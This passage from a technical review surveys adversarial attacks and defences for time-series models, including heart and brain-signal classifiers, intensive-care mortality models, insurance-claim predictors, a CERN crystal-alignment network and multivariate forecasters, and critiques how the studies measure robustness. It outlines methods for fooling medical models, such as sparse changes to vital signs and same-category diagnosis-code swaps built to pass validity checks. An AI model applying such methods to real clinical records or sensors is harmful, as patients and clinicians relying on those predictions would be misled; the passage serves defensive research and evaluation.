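$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i + \delta), y_i\big),$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ sample recordings. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, cite a 2021 study by Liu, Meng and colleagues of universal perturbations for convolutional networks that classify EEG, the brain's electrical activity recorded from the scalp. A fixed signal has a weakness of its own, since a defender who collects enough altered inputs could look for the component they share.

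A second attack in *ECGadv* deals with two practical obstacles to attacking live heart signals. The attacker doesn't know when the recording starts, so the method optimises the perturbation over many random shifts in time. Recorders also filter out slow drift and mains hum, so the method keeps the perturbation out of those frequency bands. The attack succeeded 99.64% of the time, and the paper reports that the perturbations also worked on recordings not used to compute them. The researchers simulated the injection because they lacked the equipment to inject a real signal.

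Public EEG models create a different opening. A developer can download an encoder, a large network already trained on many EEG recordings, and build a private classifier on top of it. In their August 2026 study, Cong and colleagues gave the attacker the public encoder and 20 labelled recordings per class, but no access to the private model and no chance to query it. The attack works in three steps:

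1. It passes the labelled recordings through the encoder and averages the results for each class, which gives one typical point per class. It also rescales the encoder's output so that directions with a lot of variation within a class do not dominate.
2. It scores a new recording by how closely its encoded form matches each typical point, and treats those scores as a stand-in for the private classifier.
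3. It takes one FGSM step that lowers the score of the true class relative to the others. No sample changes by more than a tenth of its channel's standard deviation.

The tasks were recognising imagined movements, recognising emotions and detecting seizures. Across 36 combinations of task, general-purpose encoder, training method and test design, balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) fell by an average of 22.90 percentage points. The average drop was 31.78 points when the developer left the encoder unchanged and 14.02 points when they retrained it along with the classifier.

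Retraining therefore helps, but not reliably. With an encoder specialised for imagined movement, the retrained model's score still fell from 58.33% to 9.72% on people it had not been trained on, below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes.

In the main experiment, the attacker's 20 recordings per class came from the same pool as the private model's training data, although no recording was used for both. Real attackers would rarely have such a close match. In a more realistic test, Cong and colleagues took the labelled recordings from one person in a different data set, and the average drop across six private models was 16.70 points. Some targets were also weak before the attack, such as the seizure detectors, which scored only 54% to 68% on new patients, where guessing gives 50%.

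### A few changed values

Sun and colleagues wanted to find the measurements that a mortality model relies on too heavily, so that staff could check them more carefully. They took 37,559 records from MIMIC-III, a large database of intensive-care stays, and arranged them as tables of 19 vital signs and laboratory values over 48 hours. Their model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the hours in order. Its area under the curve was 0.909, which means that it gave a patient who died a higher predicted risk than one who survived about 91% of the time.

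The attack changed about 3% of the table's 912 entries (about 27), none by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 after rescaling. This turned a correct prediction of survival into one of death for more than half of the patients. Turning predicted deaths into predicted survivals was harder.

A change of 0.15 is modest but noticeable. If the heart rates in the data ranged from 40 to 130 beats a minute, it would equal 13.5 beats a minute. A nurse might question such a reading, but it would still be possible.

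The usual $L_\infty$ budget fits this attack badly. At its largest, the attack makes 27 changes of 0.15, for a total of 4.05. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.15 would cover these changes, but it would also let the attacker change all 912 entries by that much, for a total of 136.8. Training against that budget would mostly prepare the model for records that no patient could have. A budget small enough to rule those out, say 0.01 per entry, would exclude the sparse attack.

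*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) introduced LAVA, an attack designed to change as few features of a record as possible. It chooses the features by combining estimates of each one's influence on the output with the model's attention weights, which set how much each part of the record counts. The attack reduced the area under the precision-recall curve, a score that falls as false alarms make up more of the flagged cases, from 0.5 to 0.08.

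LAVA looks much weaker in a later comparison. *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) ran it on diagnosis codes and found that it changed the prediction for only 10.85% to 12.34% of test patients, depending on the disease. The two results don't contradict each other, because they use different data and measure different things, but they show that a headline figure means little unless the attack budget and the measure are reported with it.

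### Changes that must stay medically plausible

Ye and colleagues' main attack targeted models that predict heart failure, kidney disease or dementia from insurance claims. An average patient had about 40 visits with four or five diagnosis codes each. The attacker could see the model's output score but not its workings. Within 20 visits, the attacker could replace up to five codes, each with another from the same diagnostic category. The method learned by trial and error which visit and code to attack, tried up to ten substitutes and kept the one that changed the score most.

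Averaged over three models, the attack succeeded for 11.83% of patients in the heart-failure data, 14.55% in the kidney data and 15.30% in the dementia data. Random substitutions succeeded for about 1%. These percentages are of all test patients, including those the model had already misclassified, so the attack overturned a larger share of the correct predictions.

In one example, three substitutions lowered a patient's heart-failure score from 0.70 to 0.33. One of them replaced the code for lower back pain with one for a neck disorder in the same category. The new code looks ordinary on a claim and would pass a check that only tests whether each code is valid. But it describes a different complaint, so a substitution within a category can change the record's meaning.

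*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) applied stricter rules. It attacked models that predict how long a patient will go before an acute kidney injury, using the records of 77,809 hospital patients. The attack can remove, add or replace codes. An added or substituted code must be next to an existing one in a medical ontology (a tree of related diagnoses or drugs), and the two must occur together often in real records. A separate neural network must also rate the altered record as at least 0.90 similar to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical.

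The c-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. When Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues attacked all 3,549 patients in their target set, the c-index of four models fell from 0.62–0.71 to 0.06–0.08, which means the rankings were almost completely reversed. They sorted patients by their true outcomes and pushed each prediction in the most harmful direction. Nobody knows those outcomes when the model makes its prediction, although they suggest that an attacker could estimate the order from early medical judgement.

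The similarity rule also allows larger changes than its threshold suggests. In the paper's case study, the attack made 11 changes to the record of a patient with 44 codes, and the network still gave the original and altered records a similarity of 0.96. The attack most often added a diagnosis of heart attack, in 12.4% of cases. The paper cites evidence that a heart attack raises the risk of acute kidney injury 2.6-fold. A model that predicts an earlier injury after such a change may be correct, because the altered record describes a sicker patient. In that case, the record is not an adversarial example.

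Plausibility rules therefore constrain the attacker but do not catch every attack. Rules against impossible values or incompatible diagnoses would stop crude attacks, but attacks like these are designed to pass those rules. Detecting such attacks would require evidence from outside the record, such as the original laboratory report.

### Unequal weight of time steps

Sun and colleagues found that their attack mainly altered readings from the most recent hours. They attribute this to the LSTM, which gradually forgets older readings. Respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and sodium were exceptions and tended to be more sensitive earlier in the stay.

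Data preparation probably explains part of the pattern. The researchers aligned all records at the most recent hour and filled the start of short ones with a placeholder. The median record had 32 time points in a 48-hour table, so the first 16 hours contained no measurements for at least half of the patients.

In *SurvAttack*, the last of five visits received 63.0% of the code additions, 51.5% of the removals and 55.1% of the replacements. But the last visit may also contain more codes. In the case study, it had 34 of the patient's 44 codes and received 7 of the 11 changes, fewer per code than the earlier visits. A fair measure of a visit's sensitivity would divide the number of changes by the number of possible changes.

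Late changes remain a concern even if the model weighs all hours equally, because an attacker on a live stream can change only the readings still to come. A defender should therefore test late changes separately, since an average over attacks at random times could hide their effect.

### What the attackers could see and change

Five of these nine studies give the attacker inside knowledge of the model throughout, and the others relax that assumption in different ways.

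| Study | Knowledge of the model | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ismail Fawaz and colleagues | Full | The series to alter |
| Harford and colleagues | Full, or output labels only | Other series from the same task |
| Han and colleagues | Full | The recording to alter |
| *ECGadv* | Full | The recording, or similar ones for the live attack |
| Cong and colleagues | Public encoder only | 20 labelled recordings per class |
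| Sun and colleagues | Full | The patient's record |
| LAVA | Full or partial | The patient's record |
| Ye and colleagues | Output scores | Many queries about altered versions of a record |
| Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues | Predicted times | Many queries, and an estimate of patients' true order |

Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge is fair when testing a defence, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often attacks happen or succeed in practice. All nine studies also write the change directly into the model's input, except for the simulated injection in *ECGadv*. Their success rates measure how often an attack works once the attacker can change the input. They don't account for the difficulty of gaining physical access to a sensor or a hospital's database.

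Low attack success rates are also a weak basis for choosing a model design. Ye and colleagues recommend Transformers, which process all visits in parallel, because their attack succeeded less than 5% of the time against one Transformer on the heart-failure and dementia data. On the kidney data, however, it succeeded 12.93% of the time against the same Transformer and 8.84% of the time against the recurrent model they compare it with.

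## Experiments on hardening time-series classifiers

Adversarial training is the defence with the best evidence on general time-series benchmarks. Most alternatives have been tested only against standard attacks, so their reported gains are hard to trust.

### Image defences on pen movements

Siddiqui, Dengel and Ahmed (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Time-Series Data*, took three defences that had survived strong attacks on images and tested them on time series. They show results for one data set, which contains 2,858 recordings of characters written on a tablet. Each recording has 206 time steps and three channels, two for the pen's movement and one for the force on its tip. The model had to classify each recording as one of 20 characters, and 869 recordings were used for testing. The researchers rescaled the data to a standard deviation of 1 and let the attacker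 change each value by up to 0.3.

The first defence was adversarial training with PGD. The second, TRADES, trains on unaltered inputs but adds a penalty when an altered input gets a different output:

$$\min_\theta \left\{ L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big) \right\}.$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and $1/\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The third defence, feature denoising, adds layers to the network that replace each internal value with an average of similar ones.

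Siddiqui and colleagues used five attacks, the strongest of which was PGD with ten random starts of 100 steps each. In the worst case, the undefended model's accuracy fell almost to zero. Adversarial training and TRADES both made the model much harder to fool, and they conclude that these defences work about as well on time series as on images. They plot robust accuracy as curves for perturbation budgets from 0.05 to 0.3 but do not list the values.

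The drop in clean accuracy is clearer. Accuracy fell from 98.16% without a defence to 95.40% with adversarial training and 95.05% with TRADES at a penalty weight of 1. Heavier TRADES penalties increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy, which was 97.70% at a weight of 0.1 and 88.61% at a weight of 10.

Adding denoising to an ordinarily trained model lowered both clean accuracy and robustness. Adding it to adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by a further 0.69 points (only six of the 869 test characters) and slightly reduced robustness. Denoising did help TRADES, but training often failed to converge with penalty weights above 1.

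These tests come close to being adaptive. Adversarial training and TRADES change only the model's weights, so PGD can use the model's gradients directly. Siddiqui and colleagues also attacked with the true labels, which prevents an attack from accidentally correcting a wrong answer. One of their two black-box attacks adds little, because it minimises Euclidean distance and they had to discard any result that exceeded the per-value limit. They report consistent results on several other data sets but don't show them.

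### Training against time-warped examples

A model trained this way has only met changes to individual values. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, propose RO-TS, which trains against worst cases under a distance that tolerates shifts in time. Let $d_\pi$ be the total difference between paired points under one alignment, or pairing, $\pi$. DTW uses only the smallest total, whereas RO-TS uses the global alignment kernel, which combines all of them:

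$$k(x, x') = \sum_{\pi} \exp\left(-\frac{d_\pi(x, x')}{\nu}\right), \qquad D(x, x') = -\nu \log k(x, x').$$

Suppose two short series have three possible alignments, with totals of 1, 2 and 3. DTW gives a distance of 1. With $\nu = 1$, the kernel is $e^{-1} + e^{-2} + e^{-3} \approx 0.553$, so the kernel distance $D$ is about 0.59. With $\nu = 0.1$, the first term is much larger than the others and $D$ is almost exactly 1. The kernel distance therefore approaches DTW as $\nu$ shrinks. It has the advantage of changing smoothly, whereas DTW can switch abruptly from one best alignment to another, which makes DTW's gradient awkward to use.

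The training problem is

$$\min_w \max_{a} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \ell\big(f(x_i + a_i, w), y_i\big) + \lambda \log k(x_i, x_i + a_i) \Big],$$

where $w$ are the model's weights and $a_i$ is the perturbation of the $i$-th training series. The attacker gains by raising the loss $\ell$ and pays for moving away from the original. There is no fixed perturbation budget, since $\lambda$ only sets the price. The algorithm keeps a perturbation for every training series, starting from zero, and repeats four steps:

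1. It draws a batch of series and adds their current perturbations.
2. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch.
3. It samples some of the alignments and uses them to update a running estimate of the kernel for each series.
4. It adjusts each perturbation to raise the loss, using that estimate to charge for distance.

The sampling in step 3 saves most of the computation. The exact kernel takes time proportional to the square of the series' length, and the sampled version takes time proportional to the length. Belkhouja and colleagues prove that the procedure converges, under assumptions that rule out poor local optima. Deep networks don't satisfy those assumptions in general, and the proof concerns whether training reaches its goal, so it certifies nothing about the finished model. (Two of the same researchers produced robustness certificates in separate work.)

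The RO-TS experiments cover nine data sets, five with one channel and four with 4 to 28 channels. The series are short, from 30 to 144 steps. Under FGSM, PGD and random noise, RO-TS models were in most cases more accurate than models trained on FGSM or PGD examples. All the clean and robust accuracies are given in plots.

The most informative comparison is between RO-TS and a version that uses Euclidean distance instead of the kernel but is otherwise the same. The Euclidean version did much worse on three data sets, including one of heart traces and one of racket-sport movements, and about as well on at least two others. This is decent evidence that the choice of distance matters for some tasks.

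The comparison with PGD training is harder to interpret. A model trained on PGD examples usually does well against PGD, but here it did worse than the RO-TS model on that attack, which may mean that the baseline was poorly tuned. The attacks also weren't adapted to the defence. RO-TS trains a model to withstand warped series, but FGSM and PGD change individual values, so the experiments don't measure how well the model withstands warping.

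*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) describes DTW-AR, an attack that searches for adversarial examples within a dynamic time warping (DTW) budget. DTW-AR draws a random alignment at the start and keeps it fixed. It then changes the series by gradient descent on two terms, one that favours a chosen wrong class and one that penalises distance along the fixed alignment. Recomputing the best alignment after every small step would be slow and would find only examples that suit one alignment. Because DTW is the minimum distance over all alignments, an example that stays within budget along the fixed alignment also stays within the DTW budget.

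The series from the first section, with a spike at the second or the third of five positions, show how the randomly drawn path affects the measured distance. If the path pairs each point with the point at the same position, moving the spike gives a distance of 2, one for the height lost and one for the height gained. If it pairs position 2 of the original with position 3 of the altered series, the distance can be 0. Different paths lead to different adversarial examples, and Belkhouja and colleagues use this variety for adversarial training. They report that the attack fools networks more effectively than earlier methods and that training on its examples improves robustness.

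The benefit they claim for DTW, however, depends on how the researcher sets the bound for each task. They argue that a Euclidean budget can admit series that truly belong to another class, and they show for one data set that classes separate better under DTW. But they also prove that, for the same numerical bound, the DTW set contains the whole Euclidean set (using squared distance) and more. Any series of the wrong class in the Euclidean set is therefore also in the DTW set, and DTW can exclude it only if its bound is tighter.

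### Smooth perturbations and detectors

Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, tested defences against smooth perturbations of the kind that Han and colleagues had used on heart traces. Their attack finds a perturbation $r$ by minimising

$$-\mu\, \text{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+r)\big) + \alpha \|r\|_2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} |r_i - r_{i+1}| .$$

The first term rewards a change in the model's output, the second keeps the perturbation small, and the third penalises every jump between neighbouring points. A sawtooth that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 over 100 points has 99 jumps of 0.2, for a total penalty of 19.8. A plateau of +0.1 in the middle of the series has two jumps of 0.1, so its penalty is 0.2 regardless of its length.

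The team ran the attack on InceptionTime, a convolutional classifier, across the 128 single-channel data sets of the 2018 UCR Archive. It changed the model's answer about as often as BIM, which they limited to a change of 0.1 per point, and it added less total noise on most data sets. The smoothness term makes the attack harder to notice, but a version without it succeeded more often on almost every data set.

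For adversarial training, Pialla and colleagues doubled each training set by adding one smooth adversarial copy of every series. They report that this makes the model less vulnerable to that specific attack. The method is weaker than the one Mądry and colleagues formulated, because it prepares the copies in advance and doesn't generate new ones as the model changes during training. A fair test would recompute the attack on the retrained network and also try jagged perturbations.

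The second defence was a deep network trained to detect altered series. It had more trouble with smooth perturbations than with jagged ones, as did people who inspected the curves. A detector that does well against FGSM and BIM may therefore succeed largely because those attacks leave sawtooth patterns.

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Time-Series Data* (2020), Abdu-Aguye, Gomaa and colleagues built a detector that treats an altered series as an outlier, so it doesn't need examples of attacks to learn from. It describes normal series using measures of unpredictability and irregularity from information theory and chaos theory, and flags any series with unusual values on these measures. The method suits signals with a regular structure, where a faint sawtooth pattern raises the irregularity but barely changes the average or the range.

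It also gives an informed attacker an obvious target. The attacker can add a term to the attack's objective that keeps those measures near their original values, much as Pialla and colleagues did for smoothness. Researchers have since reported easily circumventing a detection defence based on time-series characteristics.

### Random changes to the input

Adversarial training is slow because it requires attacking the model throughout training. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) proposes a faster alternative that alters each input before it reaches the classifier, in both training and use. Each of the five alterations lowered the clean accuracy of InceptionTime, which averaged 82.3% on the UCR Archive without them.

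| Alteration | What it does | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | Adds random noise of up to ±1 to about three quarters of the points | 77.3% |
| RandomZero | Sets about half the points to zero | 77.9% |
| SegmentZero | Sets short stretches to zero, up to a quarter of the series in all | 75.2% |
| Gaussian noise | Adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 | 75.9% |
| Smoothing | Averages neighbouring points with bell-shaped weights | 81.3% |

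Applying one randomly chosen alteration on each pass through a single model worked badly, with a clean accuracy of 62.1%. Han's preferred version trains six separate models, one for each alteration and one without any, and averages their outputs, which raised clean accuracy to 83.9%. Under PGD with changes of at most 0.1 per point, accuracy was 43.7% for the undefended model, 53.8% after PGD adversarial training and 55.9% for the six-model average. The six-model average beat adversarial training on five of the six attacks, all except BIM, where accuracy was 57.7% with adversarial training and 54.3% with the six-model average.

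Training the six models took 29% as long as adversarial training, but about six and a half times as long as training one ordinary model. A user must also run all six models for every prediction, compared with only one after adversarial training.

None of the attacks adapted to the randomness. Four of the six models alter the input differently each time, so a gradient computed on one random draw doesn't exactly fit the next. Han's theoretical argument for the defence depends on this mismatch, and Han describes the randomness as a way to disrupt gradient-based attacks, which is very close to a description of gradient masking. Han didn't test the standard attack on randomised defences, which averages the gradient over many draws.

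Many-step PGD did more damage than one-step FGSM, so the results don't show the usual warning sign of gradient masking. This is only mildly reassuring, because randomness can weaken both attacks at once. Black-box attacks would be a useful cross-check, but Han leaves them to future work.

The adversarial-training baseline may also have been too weak. Han's PGD attack moves each point by 0.0005 per step, and the training examples were generated with 40 attack steps. If training used the same step size, those examples changed each point by at most about 0.02, a fifth of the limit for the test attacks. Training on such small changes would poorly prepare a model for the larger ones in the test.

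Averaging complicates the comparison further. An average of six models usually outperforms a single model even without any defence, but Han compares the average with single models only. Comparing it with an average of six ordinary models would have separated the benefit of the alterations from that of averaging. The same doubts apply to the results on a second network, ResNet18, and a subset of the data sets, where the six-model average led on all six attacks, with 66.8% under PGD against 64.3% for adversarial training.

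### Preprocessing inside the attack

The attacks in the studies so far change the numbers that enter the network, but in a working system, software usually transforms the raw signal first. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) measured how much this step matters for a network that helps operators at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, align crystals in the Large Hadron Collider. The crystals steer stray particles into an absorber. As a crystal rotates, two detectors record beam losses, and the network sorts each window of the two-channel signal into one of three classes. The researchers worry mainly about radiation and sensor noise, and use attacks to find the worst case within plausible limits.

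Before classification, the software rescales each channel of the window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds zeros at the front until the window has 630 points. An attack on the rescaled values can produce inputs that no signal could cause. For example, the readings 2, 4, 6 and 8 become roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an attack raises the last value to 1.44, the mean becomes 0.025, which is impossible because rescaling always gives a mean of 0. Changing the added zeros also produces an impossible input.

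Fink and colleagues therefore put the rescaling and padding inside the attacked model, so that PGD changes the raw signal and follows the gradient through every step. They also split the perturbation at time $t$ in channel $c$ into two parts:

$$\delta_{t,c} = \epsilon_c^{\text{com}} u_t^{\text{com}} + \epsilon_c^{\text{ind}} u_{t,c}^{\text{ind}}, \qquad |u| \le 1.$$

The first part is common to both channels because both detectors respond to the same beam. The second part is independent noise. In the main test, the limits were 0.10 and 0.02 of each channel's standard deviation.

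On 296 test windows, the original network had a clean accuracy of 93.9%, and the full attack left 79.4% of windows unharmed. A naive attack on the rescaled values, with no restriction on padding, appeared to leave only 9.5% unharmed. But most of its examples no longer worked when the researchers passed them through the real software, and the share of unharmed windows rose to 76.7%.

Ignoring preprocessing can also make a model look more robust than it is. When the attack was free to change the padding, 71.6% of windows seemed safe. After the researchers discarded the examples that failed in the real pipeline, that figure rose to 91.9%, compared with 79.4% under the full attack. The first attack had missed some feasible changes because it was pursuing impossible ones.

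Another naive attack, which restored the padding and rescaling afterwards, left only 66.9% of windows unharmed even in the real pipeline, compared with 79.4% for the full attack. If its examples satisfied all the constraints, the 79.4% would overstate the classifier's robustness. More likely, the check covered the padding and each channel's total limit but did not enforce the split between common and independent noise.

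Fink and colleagues then continued training the network on fresh PGD examples. Clean accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.3%, a difference of one window. Robustness improved at every budget, rising from 87.2% to 91.9% at half the main budget, from 79.4% to 86.2% at the main budget, and from 39.2% to 57.8% at double the main budget. This result is more credible than most here because the attack went through the whole pipeline and the defence does not mask gradients, but it covers only one network and one task.

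Operators watch how the classification develops during a scan, so a single wrong window may do little harm. In the last experiment, Fink and colleagues tried to produce a run of wrong answers. Neighbouring windows overlap, so an attacker must apply the same change to the readings they share. The team optimised one perturbation over windows 190 to 205 of a single scan, and it smoothly changed the classification across those windows from "channeling", the sign of correct alignment, to "partial well". One scan can't show how common such runs are, but this result shows that requiring several consecutive windows to agree would not always protect the operator.

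### Why the figures do not compare

The next table shows one defence per study, so reading down a column would be misleading. Each arrow runs from the undefended model to the defended one.

| Study and defence | Data shown | Budget per value | Clean accuracy | Robustness | Attack fitted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues, adversarial training | One set, 3 channels | 0.3 standard deviations | 98.2% → 95.4% | Near 0% → higher, in plots | Nearly: white-box, whole model |
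| Belkhouja and colleagues, RO-TS | Nine sets, 1 to 28 channels | Price on distance during training | In plots | In plots | No |
| Han, six-model average | 128 sets, 1 channel | 0.1 in the data's units | 82.3% → 83.9% | 43.7% → 55.9% | No |
| Fink and colleagues, further adversarial training | One set, 2 channels | 0.12 of each channel's standard deviation | 93.9% → 94.3% | 79.4% → 86.2% | Nearly: white-box, whole pipeline |

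Similar perturbation budgets are not equivalent across datasets, because the same limit is stricter for data on a larger scale. The undefended model of Siddiqui and colleagues collapsed under attack, while Han's still classified 43.7% of examples correctly. Siddiqui and colleagues used a limit three times as large, which could account for much of that gap on standardised data.

The studies also use different measures. Siddiqui and colleagues measure accuracy under attack, while Fink and colleagues define robustness as the share of windows whose prediction the attack fails to change, whether or not that prediction was correct. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 series correctly, and an attack changes 30 of those correct predictions but none of the wrong ones. The model scores 50% by the first measure and 70% by the second.

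Small test sets make results imprecise. With 296 windows, a measured 57.8% has a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points, and more if several windows come from the same scan. Averages over an archive hide this problem because they weight a data set with 30 test series the same as one with thousands, even though a single series shifts the smaller set's accuracy by more than three percentage points.

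Most of the variety in this evidence comes from single-channel series. Han and Pialla and colleagues used only these, whereas activity recognition, machine monitoring and bedside care usually combine several sensors. Extra channels give an attacker more values to change, but they can also restrict the attack if the sensors respond to the same event and their readings must agree. Of the studies here, only the one at CERN included such a link between channels in the attack budget, and it had just two channels.

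## Experiments on forecasters and anomaly detectors

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the classifier's answer. A forecaster predicts future values from past ones, so the success of an attack on it depends on how much error the attack adds. Attacks on anomaly detectors usually aim to suppress the alarm during a real fault.

### Error without a known answer

FGSM and PGD raise the model's loss, but computing the loss requires the correct output, which for a forecast isn't known yet when the attacker has to act. The attacker therefore can't be sure which direction to push the forecast. Suppose a grid operator's model forecasts a demand of 100 megawatts and the true demand turns out to be 110. Pushing the forecast down to 92 raises the error from 10 to 18, but pushing it up to 108 cuts the error to 2.

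Researchers who work on stored data know the true future values and often let the attack use them. A real attacker does not know these values, but could still push the forecast towards a chosen value or away from the model's original forecast.

The choice of measure also matters, because a defence can lower a forecaster's error under attack without reducing the error that the attack adds. Suppose an undefended forecaster has an error of 10 on clean data and 14 under attack, and a defended one has 7 and 12. The defended model is the better one to use, but the attack adds 5 to its error and only 4 to the undefended model's. The gain therefore comes from better forecasting in general, not from resistance to the attack.

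### Smoothing a forecast

*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022), by Yoon, Park and colleagues, adapts randomised smoothing to models that output a probability distribution over future values. Their example is DeepAR, a recurrent network. The smoothed forecaster combines the forecasts it makes from noisy copies of the input, rather than taking a vote over them. Yoon and colleagues also train the network on noisy series to help it cope with the noise that smoothing adds, and they show a case in which the smoothed model's forecast changes less when an attacker alters the input.

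Their method handles one series at a time, so the attacker has to alter the history of the series that the model forecasts. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) removed that requirement in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*.

### Attacking one series through others

A multivariate forecaster predicts several related series together, using the past values of each to predict the others. Liu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a wrong forecast for one stock and trades in other stocks to get it. Checking the target stock's history would not reveal the attack.

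Let $x$ be the history of all the series, $z$ their future and $I$ the set of series whose forecasts the attacker wants to spoil. The attack looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \Big\| \mathbb{E}\big[\chi(z) \mid x+\delta\big] - t_{\text{adv}} \Big\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{t,i} |\delta_{t,i}| \le \eta, \;\; s(\delta) \le \kappa, \;\; \delta^{I} = 0 .$$

Here $\chi(z)$ is the part of the forecast that the attacker cares about and $t_{\text{adv}}$ is the value the attacker wants it to take. No entry may change by more than $\eta$, the attacker may alter at most $\kappa$ series, and the target series stay untouched. Trying every combination of series would take too long, so the deterministic version of the attack approximates the solution:

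1. It runs PGD on all the series at once.
2. It adds up the absolute changes to each series outside the target set.
3. It keeps the changes to the $\kappa$ series with the largest totals and sets all others to zero.

A probabilistic version of the attack learns the probability of altering each series and the form of the alteration, then draws a perturbation at random. The limit of $\kappa$ altered series applies only on average, so a single draw can alter more. This gives the probabilistic attack a small advantage over the deterministic one at the same $\kappa$.

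The target model was DeepVAR, a multivariate relative of DeepAR, forecasting ten series. Liu and colleagues scored it with the weighted quantile loss, which compares a range of predicted quantiles with the true value and is lower for better forecasts. On electricity data, the deterministic attack raised the loss for one target series by 20% when it altered one other series and by 102% when it altered five. The probabilistic attack with $\kappa = 5$ more than tripled the loss.

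An attack designed for a single-series model did much less damage than the multivariate attack. When it altered the one series that the multivariate attack had picked, it raised the loss from 0.288 to 0.322, while the multivariate attack raised it to 0.390. A defence tested only with single-series attacks could therefore look better than it is.

### Smoothing and a learned attacker compared

Liu and colleagues compared smoothing with a simpler method, which trains on noisy data but doesn't average the forecasts afterwards. They also propose mini-max defence, a form of adversarial training in which the attacker is a model that learns too. Training alternates between the two models, holding one fixed while updating the other. The attacker is updated to choose series and perturbations that increase the squared error of the forecast, and the forecaster is updated to make the true future more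 probable given the altered history. The training attacker is not given the series that a real attacker will target, or told how many other series that attacker will alter.

The table shows part of the results for two data sets. Traffic has two target series and Electricity has one.

| Data and attack | Limit $\kappa$ | No defence | Noisy training | Smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
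| Traffic, no attack | – | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, deterministic | 3 | 0.215 | 0.188 | 0.189 | 0.169 |
| Traffic, deterministic | 9 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Traffic, probabilistic | 3 | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.247 | 0.171 |
| Traffic, probabilistic | 9 | 0.408 | 0.354 | 0.338 | 0.191 |
| Electricity, no attack | – | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Electricity, deterministic | 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
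| Electricity, probabilistic | 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| Electricity, probabilistic | 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

The mini-max defence works well on Traffic, where the strongest deterministic attack adds only 0.013 to the defended model's loss, compared with 0.235 for the undefended model. The defence was trained against an attacker that resembles the probabilistic attack, so its success against the deterministic one is good evidence that it did not just learn to resist one kind of perturbation. On Electricity the defence barely helps, as the attack adds 0.535 to the loss with it and 0.543 without it.

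Smoothing looks useful in the table mainly because the smoothed model forecasts better even without an attack. On Traffic, the strongest deterministic attack adds 0.271 to the smoothed model's loss, more than it adds to the undefended model's. In some cells, the total loss is also higher with a defence. For example, all three defended models do worse than the undefended model when the probabilistic attack on Electricity is limited to one series.

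Small differences between these results mean little. Liu and colleagues list the Electricity losses without an attack twice, once beside each type of attack, and the mini-max model's loss is 0.215 in one place and 0.234 in the other. The undefended Traffic model also forecasts slightly better under a weak attack than under none, which can happen when an attack pushes the forecast towards a chosen value instead of away from the true one.

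Part of any gain may also arise only because an attack made for one model transfers poorly to another, unless Liu and colleagues recomputed the attacks against each defended model.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a perturbation $\delta$ can shift the smoothed forecast's cumulative probabilities by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_F/\sigma$, where $d$ is the number of series, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\|\delta\|_F$ is the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation. Probabilities never differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only for small perturbations. With ten series and a noise level of 0.1, $\|\delta\|_F$ must be below about 0.032. The proof assumes noise of the same size everywhere, but the experiments scaled the noise to each value, so the proof does not directly cover the model in the table.

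### What the percentages compare

Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues tested defences for two LSTM forecasters in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024). One predicted a household's electricity use from the previous day's readings, and the other predicted how many days a hard disk had left before it failed. They attacked both models with FGSM and BIM, then retrained each on a mixture of original and adversarial examples. According to the abstract, the defences reduced the root mean squared error (RMSE) by 72.41% on the electricity data and 94.81% on the hard-disk data.

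Those percentages compare the undefended model's error on attacked data with the retrained model's error on clean data. For electricity, the undefended model had an average RMSE of 0.2907 over the five budgets used in the BIM attack, while the retrained model's RMSE was 0.0802 on clean data and 0.0949 on attacked data. The clean figure gives the published reduction of 72.41%, whereas the attacked figure gives 67.35%. For the hard disks, the same correction lowers the reduction only from 94.81% to 94.77%.

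A bigger concern is that the published algorithm computes the adversarial training examples only once, against the original model, as Pialla and colleagues did. The hard-disk results suggest that the test attacks also targeted the original model. The retrained model's error under BIM stays at 0.013 as the perturbation budget grows from 3 to 11, on a scale from 0 to 255. An attack computed against the retrained model should do more damage with nearly four times the budget.

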